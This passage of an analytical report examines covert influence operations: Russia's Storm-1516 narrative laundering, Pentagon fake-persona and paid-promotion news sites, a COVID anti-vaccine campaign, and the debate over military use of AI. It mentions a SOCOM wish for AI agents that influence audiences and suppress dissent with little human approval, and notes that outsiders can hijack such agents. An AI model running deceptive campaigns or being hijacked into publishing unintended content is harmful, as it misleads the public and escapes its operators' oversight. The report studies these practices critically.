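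The main weakness is the lack of a control, a similar site that did not adopt AI over the same period. The operators may have received more money or hired more people around the same time, or there may have been more news to cover. If, for example, DCWeekly had gone from 100 articles a week to 200 while a comparable site without AI went from 100 to 150, AI would account for only 50 of the extra articles. The survey has a milder version of the same problem, since the articles from the two periods may have differed in subject as well as authorship.

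Even if AI caused the whole increase, the study provides evidence only about how many articles were produced and how attentive readers respond to them. It does not establish that the extra articles reached more readers, and the LKM network shows that thousands of articles can reach hardly any.

### Eleven stories about Zelenskyy

The 8% figure for Storm-1516's invented stories about Zelenskyy's luxury purchases comes from the second Clemson study, which Linvill, Patrick Warren and their co-authors published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

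Storm-1516 spreads its stories by narrative laundering. Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian 'narrative laundering'* defines this as spreading false or misleading information while concealing its source. In the interview with Jackson and Hendrix, Linvill describes three steps. The operators invent a story and place it online. They then use influencers to introduce it to communities that would like it to be true. If that works, ordinary people begin to repeat it without knowing where it came from. In October 2023, for example, the website of a Nigerian newspaper, *The Nation*, carried an invented story that Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, had spent $1 million on Cartier jewellery, so people who shared the story could cite a real newspaper.

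The Soviet Union also planted stories in foreign newspapers, but Linvill and Warren (2023) found in *Infektion's Evolution* that the modern campaign works faster, at greater volume and at lower cost. They noted that, unlike the Internet Research Agency, the campaign does not depend mainly on building up fake personas with large followings.

The researchers counted each story's keyword on X and read a large sample of full posts to check that they were interpreting the counts correctly. Comparing the weeks before and after a story appeared partly makes up for the lack of a control group. Output at DCWeekly might have grown for many reasons, but hardly anybody would have started writing about Zelenskyy and Cartier in the same week without the planted story. The stories also showed up in Google searches, which suggests that some real people looked them up.

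The 8% figure probably overstates what a typical Storm-1516 story achieves. The researchers chose stories that were already well documented, and a story that nobody repeats is less likely to be documented. If the campaign had also planted 33 similar stories that scored 0%, the average across all 44 would be 2%. The number of failed stories is unknown, but Russia spreads many falsehoods. Maitland and Lee (2025) reported in *400 and Counting* that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had debunked 400 false Russian claims about the war, and that influence operations, above all Storm-1516, had overtaken official state media as the main source.

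The method also works only for stories with a distinctive keyword, such as "Bugatti". It can't track a general accusation of corruption, because people were already using that word about Zelenskyy. Stories about sports cars and jewellery may also be more fun to share than most propaganda. But the count misses posts that discussed a story without using its keyword, which makes it too low. The 8% is also a share of posts rather than people, so it includes posts by the campaign's own influencers and repeated posts by the same person.

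The study did not separate AI's share of the 8% from that of the websites and influencers. To separate them, researchers would need to compare stories made with and without AI that had similar subjects and promotion, and eleven stories are too few for that comparison.

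## The Pentagon's own campaigns and how each side uses the evidence

The US military has also run covert online campaigns, and the best-documented ones drew no larger an audience than most of the campaigns AI companies have exposed. In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removed two overlapping sets of accounts that had promoted pro-Western views in Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Arabic-speaking Middle East. Both companies shared data with Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published *Unheard Voice* (2022). Some accounts posed as independent news outlets, and others belonged to invented people, several of them with AI-generated faces.

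The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers, and the two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared a connection to the US military. Two Facebook videos from fake outlets got hundreds of thousands of views, but one was about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert.

The campaigns predate ChatGPT, and the researchers describe AI-generated faces but no AI-written posts. One fake outlet translated English sources into Russian so literally that the text did not sound native. A modern language model would have fixed the translations, but not the lack of readers.

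Neither the companies nor the researchers publicly named the agency responsible. A Reuters investigation, published by TimesLIVE as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), provided stronger evidence. Reuters saw an internal document in which Twitter had traced more than 150 fake accounts to contractors and staff of US Central Command, which oversees military operations in the Middle East and Central Asia.

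*Unheard Voice* embarrassed the Pentagon enough that Colin Kahl, then its policy chief, reportedly told commands to review their online influence work. According to DiResta (2026) in *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, the concern extended beyond false claims to the fake personas themselves, which could damage US credibility even when their posts were true.

### Sixty-seven million views

DiResta, who co-wrote *Unheard Voice*, describes a newer network of seven news sites for readers in the Middle East, Latin America, Ukraine and the Indo-Pacific. The sites do not seem to rely on fake personas for promotion. Their main X accounts have few followers, but their posts have drawn more than 67 million views.

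More than 56 million of the views went to 227 tweets from the Spanish-language account of Entorno Diario, a now-closed site about Latin America. That is about 247,000 views per tweet. Its English account posted similar material and got 2,426 views on 135 tweets, about 18 each. Language explains part of the gap, since Latin Americans mostly read Spanish. But paid promotion, not language, explains why views on the network's small accounts jumped to hundreds of thousands or millions and then fell back almost to zero.

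Some of the links in this account are on record, and others are DiResta's inferences.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The US government funds the sites | Their "About" pages state it | Disclosed, but easy to miss |
| General Dynamics Information Technology, a military contractor, advertises them | Google's public records of advertisers | Documented |
| The Pentagon is behind them | The same contractor, similar page design, and tracking code shared with a site that named Central Command as its sponsor | Inferred |
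| Someone paid to promote the posts on X | Sudden peaks in views, with few followers and few people sharing | Inferred, because X has no comprehensive archive of ads |

DiResta cautions that the advertising records do not prove who commissioned the sites or controlled what they published.

The network bought reach, and its view counts are not evidence that it persuaded anyone or that AI made a difference. About a third of the Entorno Diario articles that DiResta recovered were copy from the news agency Agence France-Presse, and an advertiser can promote a human-written tweet as easily as a machine-written one.

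Most of the content was also accurate. DiResta checked 42 of the promoted articles and found one major factual error, in an article that confused Colombia's Gulf Clan with Mexico's Gulf Cartel. The slant came from which stories the editors chose and how they framed them. About 70% of the 553 recovered articles mentioned China, and none seemed to portray its role in Latin America favourably. One article tied a woman's murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital, because the victim had ended up at one farther away.

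Some users were suspicious. Twenty-four posted about 31 replies asking Grok, X's AI chatbot, to check Entorno Diario's claims, and another asked who was paying to advertise the tweet. Users attached a correction to at least one post, but they blamed bot farms working for defenders of a government. DiResta found only one user across the whole network who correctly identified US government funding, and Grok never identified it in the replies DiResta reviewed.

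DiResta concludes that audiences are not passive. That is true of the users who made the 31 requests, but the posts had 56 million views, or about 1.8 million for each request. The other viewers may have believed the posts, disbelieved them or scrolled past.

### What Special Operations Command has asked for

The US military is interested in AI for influence operations mainly because of its speed and scale. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) reports on a list of technology that US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) hoped to acquire within five to seven years. One item was a system of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with little human direction) to "increase the scale of influence operations". SOCOM's planners wrote that the online world moves too fast for military personnel to engage an online audience. They wanted to "influence audiences in real time" and "suppress dissenting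 arguments".

A SOCOM spokesperson told Biddle that the command's AI systems require human oversight and decision-making, and that its online operations do not target the American public. The oversight requirement is hard to reconcile with the request, because SOCOM would lose much of the speed it was asking for if a person had to approve every message, and oversight would be limited if messages could go out without approval.

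The wish list does not prove that SOCOM has such a system or that one would work. The operation revealed since then is much cruder. In June 2026, *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America* (Biddle, 2026) described La Tilde, a news site in Spanish and English that mixes personal finance tips with praise for US military operations. A defense official attributed the site to SOCOM's branch for Latin America. The branch's spokesperson replied only with the site's statement that the US government funds it, while Southern Command, which has overall responsibility for the region, denied any involvement.

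AI-detection software flagged some of La Tilde's text, though such software can be wrong. The images are better evidence of AI use. A promotional video shows a newspaper with a gibberish headline, and a picture of the White House is missing several columns. The site still seemed to be under construction, so it was too early to judge its audience.

### The anti-vaccine campaign

The most damaging exposure of a Pentagon campaign did not involve AI-written text. From spring 2020, the US military used fake accounts to turn Filipinos against Chinese medical aid, including the Sinovac vaccine, according to the Reuters investigation in TimesLIVE. Reuters identified at least 300 of the accounts on X. Central Command ran a version for Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that played on fears that the vaccine contained pork gelatin. At least six senior State Department officials had objected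 to the approach. The White House ordered a halt in spring 2021, but some deceptive posts continued into the summer.

Nobody knows how many people the campaign persuaded. The accounts had tens of thousands of followers in total, and Reuters could not determine how widely people saw the posts or whether they caused any deaths. Only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people had been vaccinated by June 2021, but a scare over a dengue vaccine had made many Filipinos wary years earlier, and many already distrusted China. Those conditions could have kept people from getting vaccinated even without the campaign, or they could have made the campaign unusually effective because its audience was ready to believe it.

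The consequences of a campaign being exposed are easier to see. The Philippine health department called for an investigation, according to The Diplomat's *Philippine DOH Wants Answers on US ‘Anti-Vax’ Influence Campaign* (2024). Health experts warned that doubts about one vaccine spread to others, including American ones. This had happened before in Pakistan, where the CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination programme in its hunt for Osama bin Laden. After the programme was revealed, the backlash extended to an unrelated polio vaccination campaign and included attacks on health workers.

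Pentagon policy now requires commanders to work closely with US diplomats in the country concerned and restricts psychological operations aimed at broad populations. An internal audit found that the main contractor, General Dynamics Information Technology, had done too little to hide where the accounts came from. In February 2024 the same company won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services.

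### The case for using AI

RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025) makes the most detailed case for military use. Researchers at RAND, a think tank that works extensively for the US military, interviewed experts and held a workshop on what influence staff need. They argue that AI would help these staff analyse far more data, produce content faster and run larger campaigns. They also call AI "a tool, not the answer", and found that the Pentagon had no overall plan for using it.

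These arguments are mostly about production. RAND's researchers briefly link production to effect, writing that AI could help by "improving quality (and, thus, influence)". Supporters can back that link with experiments in which AI persuaded people about as well as human writers and debaters, or better. Critics can object that researchers paid the participants for their attention.

Paid distribution partly meets it. A government with an advertising budget can buy an audience, and its cost per convert could be low even if hardly anyone responds. Suppose X charges $2 per thousand views and one view in 10,000 changes someone's mind. Then 56 million views would cost $112,000 and persuade 5,600 people, at $20 each. But both the price and the persuasion rate are invented, and the real persuasion rate could be zero.

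Advertising also weakens the argument for AI in particular. Entorno Diario got 56 million views from only 227 tweets, which a small staff could write without a language model. AI saves the most labour in campaigns that require huge amounts of text, such as those where personas hold thousands of private conversations, which a government cannot simply buy from an ad platform. Ads also leave records, and Google's led DiResta to the contractor.

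Supporters' other main argument is that the United States needs AI to compete with its rivals. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, told Biddle that China and Russia already run influence campaigns with AI at scale, and that countering them "likely requires AI at-scale responses". The Information Professionals Association's summary of the RAND study, *RAND Report Recommends Plan for DOD Influence Activities to Leverage Generative AI* (2025), also stresses the need to stay ahead of adversaries.

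Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects that a system built to counter propaganda can produce it just as adversaries do. It is also unclear why the United States should respond to fake Chinese personas with fake personas of its own, since governments can expose a campaign, ask platforms to remove it or answer it under their own name.

Supporters can fairly reply that exposure is slow. Storm-1516's stories about Zelenskyy caught on within a week, while investigators often need months. An AI system that spotted such a story on the first day and drafted a rebuttal could be valuable. But an embassy could publish that rebuttal openly, so this argument supports using AI much more than it supports using deception.

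### The case against

Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, told Biddle that US efforts of this kind "have not worked very well" and that AI tends to make campaigns "stupider, not more effective". One of his reasons is that staff working on a country they do not understand may rely on a model whose output matches what they want to hear.

The record is mixed. The fake personas described in *Unheard Voice* failed to find an audience, but the later sites paid for one. In The Intercept's *These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations* (2026), Brooking himself says that the US "could learn some lessons from Iran", whose quickly made AI content has drawn far more attention than the American sites. McNeil's *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos* (2026) describes a video in which an animated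 Iranian grills American aircraft like a kebab. Perhaps people share such videos because they are funnier than material like the American sites' article about instant payments.

Other critics care more about what happens when a campaign is exposed. Scientific American's *The Pentagon’s Antivaccine Propaganda Endangered Public Health and Tarnished U.S. Credibility* objects to both the health risk and the lost credibility. A defender of the Pentagon could answer that Chinese officials were falsely suggesting at the time that the US Army had brought COVID-19 to Wuhan, and that staying silent would also have done harm. That might justify telling people where the virus came from, but it does not justify calling a vaccine fake while scientists were still testing it. The World Health Organization later approved the vaccine.

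Disclosure is a more promising defence, because exposure should do less damage to a site that already admits who pays for it. But the Pentagon seems to be disclosing less. After 2022, sites that had named Central Command as their sponsor switched to a vaguer line about US government funding, and the newer sites use the same wording. The Intercept found no disclosure on the Instagram accounts of two of the newer sites, Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News.

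Spillover to Americans is a legal problem as well as an ethical one, because federal law forbids the Pentagon from aiming propaganda at them. Reuters found no evidence that the anti-vaccine campaign targeted Americans, and the known cases of spillover are small. Someone posted an Al-Fassel story on FreeRepublic, a conservative American message board. More worryingly, a journal article on security policy, a submission to a UN committee and a Swedish defence research report all cited Al-Fassel. An analyst who relies on one of those documents may pick up the Pentagon's framing without seeing the site.

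Some people think a democracy should not run covert propaganda even if it works. *The Case Against Covert Western Propaganda* (Uren, 2022) argues that liberal democracies should not run covert influence campaigns on social media. Evidence about engagement cannot settle that question. Supporters can point out that armies have always deceived their enemies, and few people object when a false radio signal draws soldiers away from a bridge. RAND's researchers mention an Army tool called Ghost Machine that imitates and misleads enemy soldiers. By contrast, the Filipinos who read that their face masks were fake were civilians in an allied country.

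### Can each side have it both ways?

Supporters seem to treat rivals' AI propaganda as a grave threat even though it rarely finds an audience, but much of what they write is about the future. In 2023 RAND researchers called China's manipulation of social media historically "a limited concern outside Taiwan and the United States", according to The Washington Times (2023), but thought AI could extend its reach to many more countries. A year later, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Marcellino and Narayanan (2024), in *Generative AI's Potential Role in Information Warfare*, said AI "could revolutionize" such manipulation. The small audiences so far don't contradict these warnings, though by late 2026 most of the operations that AI companies catch still reach few people.

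A country can also reasonably worry about rare successes by its adversaries without counting on any of its own. If one campaign in 50 succeeds, a country that faces 100 hostile campaigns should expect about two to succeed, which is worth preparing for. A command that runs three campaigns has only about a 6% chance of any success. The same evidence can therefore justify spending on defence without justifying a campaign in return.

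Some military warnings do not depend on mass persuasion. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports a Special Operations leader's concern that deception could make a major war more likely. A forged order or a fake video of an attack could do that by fooling a handful of commanders. View counts are almost no help in assessing that danger, and they also give no reason to build a propaganda network for the general public.

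Critics have a similar problem when they call military use both useless and dangerous, though the two claims are often compatible. A campaign can persuade no one and still put a false claim into a UN document, or anger an ally when a newspaper uncovers it. Khlaaf adds that outsiders can easily hijack AI agents, so SOCOM's system might publish things nobody there intended.

The two charges conflict when the danger is that people will believe the message. A critic who says that the anti-vaccine posts reached nobody cannot also say that they killed people. Critics can still object that officers approved the posts during a pandemic without knowing whether they would work. One officer involved told Reuters that they "weren't looking at this from a public health perspective".
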